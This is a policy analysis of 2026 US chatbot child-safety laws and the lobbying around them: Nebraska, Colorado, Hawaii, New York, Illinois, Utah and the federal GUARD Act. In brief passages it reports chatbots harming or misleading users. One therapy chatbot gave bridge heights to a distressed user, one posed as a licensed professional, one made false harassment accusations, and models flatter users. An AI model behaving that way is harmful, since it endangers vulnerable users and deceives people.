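Google took a different route from OpenAI in 2026, supporting milder chatbot bills in smaller states. In March, *Six states, one playbook*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, identified six bills that resembled a new Oregon law but gave companies more protection. They were Arizona's HB 2311, Colorado's HB 1263, Georgia's SB 540, Hawaii's SB 3001, Idaho's SB 1297 and Nebraska's LB 1185. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. All six bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside larger services, such as Meta AI in Instagram. Nebraska enacted that exemption unchanged, Colorado's legislators narrowed it and Hawaii's removed it.

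### The Oregon law and the six bills

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers only chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship, using much the same three-part test as California's vetoed AB 1064. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026), this definition is narrower and has more exemptions than those in SB 243 and Washington's law. Operators must have a suicide protocol and take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from simulating romantic interest in minors. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as under SB 243.

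Oregon was probably not the source of the shared wording. A Nebraska senator introduced LB 1185 on 21 January, six weeks before Oregon's legislature passed its final text. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) lists four things a chatbot should not do with minors: claim to be human, simulate emotional dependence, make romantic or sexual innuendos, and role-play a romance between an adult and a minor. Oregon's law lists the same four items in the same order, but the bill the Oregon Legislative Assembly first considered had no such list. Oregon's drafters may have borrowed it from a bill like Nebraska's, or both states may have used an earlier text.

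Oregon's legislators also softened their bill. They changed the break reminders for minors to every three hours instead of every hour, and dropped a duty to interrupt conversations about suicide. But they kept families' right to sue, which Nebraska's bill never included.

### Chatbots inside other services

Nebraska's law exempts "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", as long as the larger program is not itself a conversational AI service. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as introduced, used almost the same wording.

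Under this wording, the law applies to Meta AI when a teenager opens it in its own app but not in Instagram. Snapchat's My AI is exempt because it is part of Snapchat. In testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a student campaign group, pointed out that Snapchat pins My AI to the top of teenagers' chat lists and that My AI remembers earlier conversations. Character.AI gets no exemption because conversation is its whole product. The exemption therefore raises costs for Character.AI but spares social platforms that compete with it for teenagers' time.

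The Transparency Coalition told the same Hawaii committee that Google's Gemini would be exempt too. That was only partly right, because the bill would have covered Gemini's own app and website but exempted Gemini inside Gmail. A separate exemption for voice-activated assistants on consumer devices might also have applied to Gemini on a smart speaker.

Some exemption of this kind is sensible, because a writing aid in a word processor hardly needs to remind people every three hours that it isn't human. But Nebraska's wording treats an artificial friend inside a social network the same way as the writing aid.

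In May, a Colorado Senate committee adopted a narrower exemption, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026). The exemption does not cover features of social media platforms or features designed to simulate emotional companionship. The committee added it to the House's version of the bill, which suggests that the House had already removed the original exemption.

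Hawaii's legislators deleted the list of exemptions, then replaced the broad definition of a chatbot with a three-part test much like Oregon's. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now covers companions that their makers designed to simulate a relationship, whether or not they have their own apps. This may help Google more than the exemption would have. Google told legislators that it had built Gemini to avoid simulating human-like relationships with minors, so it could argue that Gemini is not a companion. The argument might not work for every assistant, since legislative staff in California thought that the version of ChatGPT Adam Raine used met a similar test.

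The table applies each state's wording to five products. The entries are inferences because no court has interpreted these laws. Colorado's entries are based on the Senate committee's text.

| Product | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own app | Covered | Covered | Only if it meets the companion test |
| Gemini inside Gmail | Exempt | Exempt | Only if it meets the companion test |
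| Meta AI's own app | Covered | Covered | Only if it meets the companion test |
| Meta AI inside Instagram | Exempt | Covered | Only if it meets the companion test |
| Character.AI | Covered | Covered | Very likely covered |

Two less noticed clauses in the Nebraska and Hawaii laws also suit Google, which runs an app store and a search engine and sells access to its AI models. The first keeps an app store or search engine from being treated as an operator just because it provides access to a chatbot. The second protects the developer of an AI model from liability under these laws when another company builds a chatbot with it. Oregon's law has neither clause, and it might even cover app stores, because it defines a companion platform to include software that "allows or facilitates" interaction with a companion.

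### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Families cannot sue under Nebraska's law, but the state's attorney general can sue for them and recover their actual damages, plus civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation. These penalties are capped at $500,000 per operator, which is about five minutes of revenue for OpenAI and was about three days' revenue for Character.AI in August 2026. A committee also weakened the attorney general's duty by changing "shall enforce" to "may enforce", according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026).

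This approach depends on the attorney general having enough staff. The Transparency Coalition's co-founder, Jai Jaisimha, told Transformer that attorneys general often have to ask legislators for money. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked legislators for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the final act contains no such funding. A July fiscal note by the Colorado General Assembly (2026) lists no extra spending or staff for that state's law.

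Hawaii's act restricts private suits more than Nebraska's does. It creates no private right of action and cannot be used "to support a private right of action under any other law". A bereaved family could still sue for negligence, because the act preserves other remedies, but the company would argue that the family could not use a breach of the act to help prove its case. But legislators deleted a special enforcement clause that had capped penalties at $1 million per operator. A violation now counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's general consumer law.

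Jaisimha told Hawaii's legislators that the industry had been neutral on private suits in California, Oregon and Washington. That is wrong for at least California, because the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked legislators to leave enforcement of SB 243 to the attorney general.

### Knowing that a user is a minor

Most of these laws' protections for children apply only if the company knows enough about the user's age. Oregon's apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Nebraska and Hawaii require "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Nebraska also limits these protections to account holders.

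Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she is nervous about starting ninth grade. The company probably has reason to believe that she is a minor, which is enough for Oregon's rules for minors to apply. In Nebraska, the company could argue that one remark does not make it reasonably certain that she is a minor. If she has not signed in, Nebraska's rules for minors do not protect her, even if her age is obvious.

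The effect on each company depends on what its accounts show about users' ages. Google knows the age of a child whose parent set up a supervised account. Character.AI could hardly deny knowing that a user was a minor if the account listed an age below 18, but it could claim uncertainty about children who said they were adults. Meta could make the same claim about a teenager who gave a false birthdate, though in Nebraska it would not need to if the teenager was using Meta AI inside Instagram.

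The Young People's Alliance wanted Hawaii to cover users a company "should reasonably know" are minors. The Chamber of Progress, which counts Google and OpenAI among its members, objected even to the weaker standard, arguing that it could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behaviour. Its vice-president Koustubh Bagchi told Transformer, "There's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive".

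Bagchi's concern is a weak criticism of Hawaii's wording, because the act does not require age checks and a company that knows less about its users has fewer duties. It applies better to the Alliance's proposal, under which a company liable for missing obvious signs would have reason to search conversations for clues or ask everyone for identification. Hawaii's legislators seem to have shared the concern, since they kept "reasonable certainty" and wrote in the act's findings that laws on AI should avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents.

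The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) instead requires operators to estimate the ages of all users, with or without accounts, using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The protections for minors then apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. On its own, this is the narrowest of the three standards, but the estimation requirement means that a company can't avoid the duties by not checking users' ages. All users have somewhat less privacy as a result, and the flexible choice of methods favours companies such as OpenAI that already have age-estimation software.

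### How Nebraska's bill became law

Google, the trade group Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber testified for Nebraska's bill at its February hearing, and nobody testified against it. The banking and commerce committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0. It was already waiting for a floor debate when Transformer wrote in March that it would probably die in committee.

On 24 March the committee's chairman, Mike Jacobson, added the chatbot provisions to LB 525, a bill on farmers' data that he had introduced for the governor. Unicameral Update's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced* reports that senators adopted the amendment 34–0. They passed the combined bill 49–0 on 10 April, and the governor signed it four days later. FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) lists the original bill as "indefinitely postponed", so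 anyone who followed only that bill might have thought the proposal had failed. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the exemption, because they were voting on farm data as well.

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) kept the exemption for embedded chatbots word for word. Its chatbot rules take effect in July 2027.

| Bill | Position in mid-March 2026 | Outcome | Exemption for embedded chatbots |
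|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Awaiting floor debate | Enacted in LB 525, 14 April | Kept |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Awaiting first hearing | Signed 29 May | Narrowed |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Passed the Senate | Signed 14 July | Removed |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Amended in the Senate | State enacted a chatbot law by spring | In the bill in March |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Passed the House and a Senate committee | Not law by spring | In the bill in March |
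| Georgia SB 540 | Passed the Senate | Not law by spring | Absent in March |

The spring results for Idaho, Arizona and Georgia come from MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), which noted that several other states had bills awaiting a governor's signature.

Campaigners may explain why the outcome in Nebraska differed from those in Hawaii and Colorado. They objected to the exemption in Hawaii and spoke out against Colorado's bill, and legislators changed both. Healthier Colorado, one of the state's campaign groups, later welcomed the result in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). Three states are too few to prove this, but the pattern is what Olson's theory would predict when only one side takes part.

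### What each side won in Hawaii

Several requests in Hawaii's published testimony match later changes to the bill. On 22 March TechNet objected to limits on targeted advertising and on profiling users to increase engagement. Two days later the Young People's Alliance asked legislators to remove the exemption for embedded chatbots and add a section against romance and manipulation from another House bill, HB 1782. The legislature's next draft dropped the advertising and profiling limits, removed the exemptions, and copied most of the HB 1782 section.

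The campaigners lost some of these provisions. On 1 April, the attorney general's office complained that terms such as "emotional dependency" were undefined. Negotiators from the two chambers later deleted the rules on manipulation and romance, along with the definitions, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026). But they also required break reminders for minors every hour instead of every three hours, and banned responses that discourage a minor from leaving. Hawaii's act still has no specific rule against a chatbot pretending to be a minor's girlfriend, as long as it avoids sexual content. Nebraska's law has such a rule, though it doesn't apply inside Instagram or Snapchat.

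Google had praised the bill in its testimony for restricting "romantic or sentient personas", and the record does not show that the company wanted the romance rules removed.

### How much did Google write?

One passage in Hawaii's act closely follows a written request from Google. On 24 March, Google's representative Nahelani Parsons asked for a duty to provide tools to manage a minor's "screen time and account settings". The next draft kept the older wording about "privacy and account settings", but the final act uses Google's phrase in a nearly identical sentence. The change was modest and may help parents, because the earlier text required tools only "as appropriate based on relevant risks", but it also removed the reference to privacy settings.

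There is no comparable evidence for the exemption. Nebraska's and Colorado's original bills and an early House draft in Hawaii list the same six exemptions in the same order and in nearly the same words. The drafters must have copied one another or worked from a common text, but the wording doesn't show who wrote the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists often supply the full text of bills. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill, though Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about the company's role.

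The Young People's Alliance also told Hawaii's legislators that the bills looked coordinated. But it cited Transformer's article, which had quoted the Alliance's director, so the two are not independent sources.

Google's lobbying elsewhere makes its involvement more plausible but doesn't establish who wrote the exemption. Jacobin's *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit* (2025) reports that before the 2026 sessions, Google gave state lawmakers gifts worth more than $2,000 to attend a private summit that covered AI. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that the company organised opposition to a California privacy bill behind the scenes while taking no official position.

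In Hawaii, Google openly supported the bill. It told legislators that Gemini already had the main safeguards and that the law would create a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. Like OpenAI with Adam's Law, Google stood to gain from rules that would require few changes to its own product. NetChoice, one of Google's trade groups, opposed the bill for going too far, according to Bos (2026), in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*. This split suggests that the bill was not simply the industry's shared programme.

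### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Campaigners also have a template, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote and put their names to. More than 70 organisations had endorsed it by February 2026. The bill would classify chatbots as products, set liability standards and let attorneys general write safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

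EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* explains that the template is meant to cover all chatbots and protect users of every age. The template therefore avoids two of the disputes over the Google-backed bills, because a chatbot inside Instagram is covered like any other and a company can't escape the general protections by claiming not to know that a user is a child.

The template also limits the use of personal data to make chatbots more companion-like, and restricts advertising based on people's chats. These rules would hurt companies that sell advertising most, including Character.AI and Meta, which EPIC says already uses chats to target ads. Replika, which relies on subscriptions, would lose less from the advertising rule but could suffer from the limits on personalisation. Companies that don't sell users' data or target ads with it would still face the bill's liability standards and any rules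 the attorney general wrote, although Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said they "don't have anything to worry about".

Legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on the template by February, and its drafters were talking to lawmakers in eight other states, including Texas and Illinois. Arizona's legislators therefore had both templates before them in the same session, and the one Google supported had passed the House by mid-March. In spring, MultiState listed four states that had enacted companion chatbot laws that year, and neither Arizona nor Vermont was among them.

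## State bans: companions for minors in New York, AI therapy in Illinois

New York's legislature passed S 9051, one of the country's strictest chatbot laws, in June 2026 without visible support from any company that sells chatbots. The law bars chatbots from acting as companions to anyone under 18, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. Illinois had banned AI therapy in 2025 with the help of a profession that competes with the chatbots. The two cases offer some evidence on whether a ban needs the support of a group with a financial interest in it.

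### What New York forbids

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that has a natural-language interface and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It lists 12 "unsafe" features that such a system may not offer to minors. In brief, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel, or deceive minors about being a machine;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
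- give personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings;
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before;
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or encourage secrecy or isolation;
- produce sexually explicit material, or put engagement ahead of its safety rules.

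The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

For an app that sells artificial friends, the law works as a ban, because these features are what make a chatbot a companion. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* calls the bill "design-based", which accurately describes its form.

The law exempts chatbots that a company offers only for customer service, or only for research, technical help or efficiency, if they cannot discuss anything else. It also exempts businesses' internal systems. It has no exemption for small companies, video games or chatbots inside larger services.

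The age rule also affects adults, who must get the restricted version until they pass an age check. A company may offer the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. It may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but must verify a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

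Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. She can also seek damages and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each affected child counted as one, the maximum penalty for 212 children would be $5.3 million, about what Character.AI earned in August 2026 and what OpenAI earns in just under an hour.

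### Which products it covers

The definition in New York's bill does not exclude general-purpose assistants, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) told parents that the bill targets only companions. ChatGPT appears to be covered, because it gives ongoing, adaptive responses on almost any subject. Teenagers could still use it for homework, and ChatGPT for Teens already avoids romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. OpenAI would have to make a bigger change to ChatGPT's memory, because New York does not let a chatbot use anything personal from an earlier session and, unlike California, makes no exception for users aged 16 and 17.

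New York's ban covers Meta's characters inside Instagram as well as outside it, unlike Nebraska's law. A character that claims to be alive or to be the child's friend would be unlawful even if the parents approved, so Meta's planned parental controls would not be enough to comply.

Character.AI's main product consists of such characters. It had already ended open-ended chats for minors, so what it now has to do is check the age of every adult customer in New York. The app earned about 44 cents per user in August, less than the cost of one age check at the invented price of 50 cents used earlier. Anthropic, whose terms restrict Claude to adults, would also have to check ages or give unchecked users the restricted version, which leaves it worse off than under Adam's Law.

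### Who wanted the law

Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) counted more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental-health practitioners among the bill's supporters, and stressed that the industry had not written it. Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that the state teachers' union also welcomed the law.

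These supporters are mostly moral campaigners, though two of the groups gain a little commercially because the ban on claiming a professional relationship stops chatbots from presenting themselves to children as therapists or teachers. Those professionals' jobs were not in immediate danger, so this gain explains little of their support. Age-assurance vendors stand to gain much more, but the campaigners' public statements do not mention them as allies.

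The technology trade group CCIA had opposed the bill since February. In July, CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) asked Hochul to veto it, arguing that the bill's vague terms would deter companies from offering useful AI to young people. CCIA suggested protecting only children under 13. The letter quoted wording on flattery and companionship that legislators had already replaced, so CCIA may have reused an earlier letter.

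The bill passed the Senate 60–0 and the Assembly 137–0 despite opposition, according to figures from the Transparency Coalition that Tech Times cites. Hochul signed it six days before an election in which controlling large technology companies was a major theme of her campaign. On 20 November, after the election, she vetoed a milder bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against that bill. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor on it. Hochul objected that it would also cover artistic work and might violate free speech.

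Both bills had nearly unanimous support in the legislature and organised opposition from technology companies. The one that imposed heavier duties survived. Bereaved parents, a prominent campaign group and the attorney general supported it, while the warning bill began after Meta's AI falsely accused legislators of harassment. Two bills are too few to separate the effect of the campaigners from that of the election, but they suggest that a strong moral case can matter more than the cost to companies.

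### What business won anyway

The January version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves and they did, a court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The presumption would have helped families greatly, because it is very hard to prove what caused a suicide.

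The Business Council, the state's main employers' group, asked in a memo dated 9 May, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), for only the attorney general to enforce the bill, with no private right to sue. It also criticized a rule that barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", which would have stopped a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you". On 11 May senators adopted a new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), without the right to sue or the pronoun rule. On 1 June they also removed another provision the memo had criticized, liability for companies that develop AI models but do not run the chatbots.

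The Business Council's requests match the amendments, but two days is very little time for a memo to change a bill. The council may have made its case earlier. It wrote in the memo that New York's first chatbot law had been in force for less than six months, which stopped being true on 5 May, so it may have drafted the text before then. Others may also have asked for the same changes, and the pronoun rule was an obvious candidate for removal.

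Legislators tightened other provisions. The January bill restricted flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final law bans it altogether. In June, legislators also added the rule against accepting an adult's own word about their age. Companies therefore reduced their exposure to lawsuits but did not weaken most of the restrictions on the product.

### New York's earlier law

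New York's 2025 law is a much milder rule about chatbot design. Legislators passed it in the state budget, according to WSKG (2025), so their votes are weak evidence of their views on chatbots. Since November 2025, the law has required companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. It protects people of every age but covers only chatbots that have memory, ask unprompted emotional questions and engage in personal dialogue.

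CCIA and the Business Council both cited this law in opposing S 9051, arguing that the state should see how the first law worked before passing a second. That is reasonable if officials are measuring the results, but it also shows how a mild law can help companies resist a stricter one later. S 9051 leaves the earlier law in force, so adults keep its protections.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bars companies from offering or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

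Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, as long as they take responsibility for the results. They need a client's written consent to record or transcribe a session with it. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would, make treatment decisions, detect clients' emotions or draw up treatment plans that no professional reviews.

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the bill and celebrated its signing alongside the state's licensing department. Clinical social workers provide much of America's therapy, so the association is both a Baptist and a bootlegger, representing people who see the harm when therapy goes wrong and people who sell the service that competes with AI therapy.

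Ash, a therapy app made by the start-up Slingshot AI, stopped serving users in Illinois. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company used a message in the app to call the law misguided and complain that it left unregulated chatbots free to do harm. Other apps stayed available in the state while their makers waited for the law to become clearer.

Ash's complaint has some merit, because ChatGPT does not advertise itself as a therapist and so seems to remain available for the same conversations. Yanes cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some people who lose a specialist app will probably turn to these products, so the ban unintentionally benefits large AI companies.

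### What the profession gains

Economists have two explanations for occupational licensing. One is that clients cannot easily judge a therapist's competence, even after treatment, so careless practitioners can undercut good ones. A licence guarantees a minimum standard. The other, from Stigler, is that a profession uses the state to keep out competitors and raise its pay. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Part of that gap could be due to better work, so the figure does not show which explanation is right.

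Suppose a therapist charges $150 a session and an app costs $20 a month (both invented). If a client replaces weekly sessions with the app, the therapist loses about $600 a month, or nothing if someone on a waiting list takes the place. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, so many therapists probably have little to fear for now. The Illinois ban is worth more to them in the long run, because it stops insurers from offering a cheap chatbot instead of expensive sessions.

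Illinois also lets therapists use AI to reduce their own costs. They fit the earlier condition for gaining from a rule, since the law protects their price while AI lowers their unit cost. Stigler's butter producers similarly wanted to suppress margarine, but the therapists are also allowed to use the product that competes with them.

### The safety case for licensed therapists

Therapists must complete a degree, supervised practice and an exam. A licensing board can revoke the licence of a therapist who abuses clients, and clients can sue for malpractice. Therapists also have legal duties to keep what clients tell them confidential, report child abuse and act when a client may be about to hurt someone. Chatbots have no licence that a board could revoke, and their users may not know who can read what they write.

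Good therapy often means disagreeing with the client, which is difficult for a product that people stop using when it annoys them. Chatbots may also claim qualifications they lack. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed professional. In a 2025 study, Stanford researchers told therapy chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. One chatbot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

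These are good reasons to stop chatbots from impersonating therapists and to set safety standards for them, but weaker reasons to ban AI therapy outright. The Stanford tests used models that companies have since replaced, and the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. In a 2025 Dartmouth College trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, the symptoms of users with depression fell by 51% on average, far more than those of people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the result supports only supervised AI therapy. Illinois bans AI from talking to clients as a therapist whether or not it is supervised.

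### Utah's alternative

Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Companies may not sell users' health information or conversations. They must label advertisements and may not use what people tell the chatbot to target them. The law applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with mental health, so it too mostly leaves out general assistants.

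A company gets a defence in some legal actions if it writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. ITIF praises the law for requiring licensed therapists to help develop and review the chatbot, and for requiring tests to show that it is no riskier than a human therapist. But these are only conditions of the defence, so a company can operate without meeting them if it accepts the legal risk.

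The defence favours companies that can afford clinicians, tests and lawyers. A start-up with two programmers gets less protection, even if its chatbot is equally safe. Therapists gain some consulting work but lose the exclusive right to treat people. To use invented figures again, if one therapist can see 25 clients a week, 10,000 weekly clients need 400 therapists under Illinois's rule, while in Utah five therapists might be enough to review a chatbot that serves all of them.

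The table shows how the four laws probably apply to several products. No court has ruled on these questions.

| Product | New York, 2025 | New York, from 2027 | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Only if it meets the companion test | Covered | Not covered unless offered as therapy | Probably not covered |
| Meta's characters | Probably covered | Covered | Only characters offered as therapists | Only characters offered as therapists |
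| Character.AI | Covered | Covered | Only characters offered as therapists | Only characters offered as therapists |
| Ash | Probably covered | Covered | Banned | Allowed with conditions |

### The case against bans, and the campaigners' answers

Groups with different interests oppose bans, including the industry-funded ITIF and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for free expression and consumers' rights online. Public Knowledge supports holding companies liable for harm to any user. Its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that a ban for minors, like the one in the federal GUARD Act, leaves companies free to treat everyone else as they like. It prefers a separate, safer version for minors. It also warns that making AI developers liable could entrench the largest companies, since OpenAI can easily withstand a lawsuit that could ruin a small open-source project.

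New York's law lets companies build safer companions for minors, and the 2025 law still protects adults. Legislators removed developers' liability before the final vote. But the law is still harder on small companies than on large ones, because every operator needs age checks, regardless of size.

ITIF objects that age checks make adults give up some privacy to use an ordinary service. It would instead have parents mark a device as a child's. New York's lawmakers tried to limit the intrusion by requiring companies to offer an alternative to official identification and to delete the data immediately after the check. Those safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but adults must still go through the check. ITIF's method would protect only children whose parents use it.

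ITIF's point about losing round-the-clock support matters most for teenagers who cannot talk safely to their parents. Campaigners reply that the law leaves chatbots available and removes only features that James Steyer of Common Sense Media called "dangerous, and even deadly" in a statement that Yanes quotes. A teenager in New York can still ask a chatbot about depression or coming out, but the law takes away a chatbot that acts as a friend and remembers the last conversation, which some lonely teenagers will miss.

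The two sides disagree most sharply about flattery. ITIF cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that lawmakers should not ban what users want. The finding supports the campaigners at least as well, because if people prefer chatbots that mislead them, competition will not correct the problem, and children are especially unlikely to correct it themselves.

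Even people who accept the law's aims may worry about its wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, telling a pupil which of two essays is better might count as a personal opinion, and saying "Great question" might count as flattery. The attorney general can clarify such cases through regulations, which gives companies another chance to lobby.

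The limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. The law forbids chatbots to use sensitive information about a child's health after 12 hours or in a later session, with no exception for emergencies. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are dangerous, the chatbot is not allowed to take Monday's conversation into account. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, by LaCasse, reports that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a child's health, but the law restricts how they use it.

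## Congress: the GUARD Act, its rivals and the money spent

Congress has been considering a ban on AI companions for minors since October 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. One Senate committee approved the ban in spring 2026. Another approved a milder plan in August, based on a bill that OpenAI had endorsed. Neither had become law when Congress returned after the November election. The largest AI companies also want a federal law that overrides the states' rules, which the GUARD Act would not do.

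### How the GUARD Act changed

Seven Republicans and 13 Democrats sponsored the GUARD Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Meta Targeted in Bill to Restrict Chatbots for Kids* (2025), they introduced it after parents testified that chatbots had abused their children and led to their deaths. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill in April 2026 at a markup, a meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both the old and new texts.

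| Provision | October 2025 | After the markup |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Human-like chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, and also shows lasting affection, engages with users' emotional disclosures or plays a lasting character |
| Who must prove their age | Users of any general chatbot | Users of companions |
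| Proof of age | Government identification or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app-store records based on verified identification |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Offence concerning suicide | Recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages anyone to attempt it | Recklessly offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to attempt it |
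| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Attorney general's regulations | Any needed to carry out the act | None that add duties the act does not authorise |

The most important change is that the second version requires age checks only for AI companions. Under the first, an adult would have had to prove their age to ask ChatGPT for a recipe. The change greatly reduces costs for makers of general assistants if their products fall outside the definition of a companion.

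It is unclear whether the new definition covers ChatGPT. If a teenager tells it about a painful break-up and it consoles them, the conversation involves an emotional disclosure, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot was simulating "emotional interaction". EFF considers the new definition narrower than the old one but still unclear at the margins. OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by making its version for teenagers less sympathetic, but some teenagers might then get less comfort when they need it.

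The bill applies to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public. It has no exemption for small companies or for chatbots inside larger services, so unlike Nebraska's law, it would cover Meta's characters in Instagram. The new text seems to exempt developers that only supply their models to other businesses.

EFF criticised the original ban for giving parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal a mistaken age estimate. The rewrite added neither, but it did let companies rely on age records from an app store or operating system. That would shift some of the work of checking ages to Apple and Google, as Meta has long wanted. The records must come from verified identification, so California's device signal, which relies on whatever age the account holder enters, would probably not be enough.

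Age-assurance vendors would benefit from either version, because companies would have to recheck users' ages periodically. The new text also bars vendors with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which protects the remaining vendors from some foreign competition.

The penalties could ruin a small company. Twenty-one violations at $250,000 each would have cost Character.AI about as much as it earned in August 2026, whereas OpenAI earns enough to cover one violation in less than three minutes. Families could not sue under the act, and state attorneys general could seek court orders but not damages.

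EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* argues that the bill would consolidate power in the largest companies and push smaller developers out. The cost of age checks makes that plausible. But if large companies valued this effect highly, they would probably have supported the bill, and OpenAI endorsed its rival. The Chamber of Progress, one of OpenAI's trade groups, opposed a ban when the GUARD Act appeared and asked instead for transparency and limits on manipulative design.

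### The parents' campaign

Just before the markup, Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss wrote to the leaders of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees. Furniss is another mother who says a chatbot harmed her child. Hundreds of others signed the letter, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, and the four parents planned to attend the markup. The parents contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals for "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Axios took this as a reference to the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced days earlier.

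Unlike most campaign documents on AI companions, the letter cites industry support as evidence against a bill. Such support is a useful warning, but it doesn't reliably show that a bill is bad. OpenAI also supported Adam's Law, for example, which the Raines welcomed.

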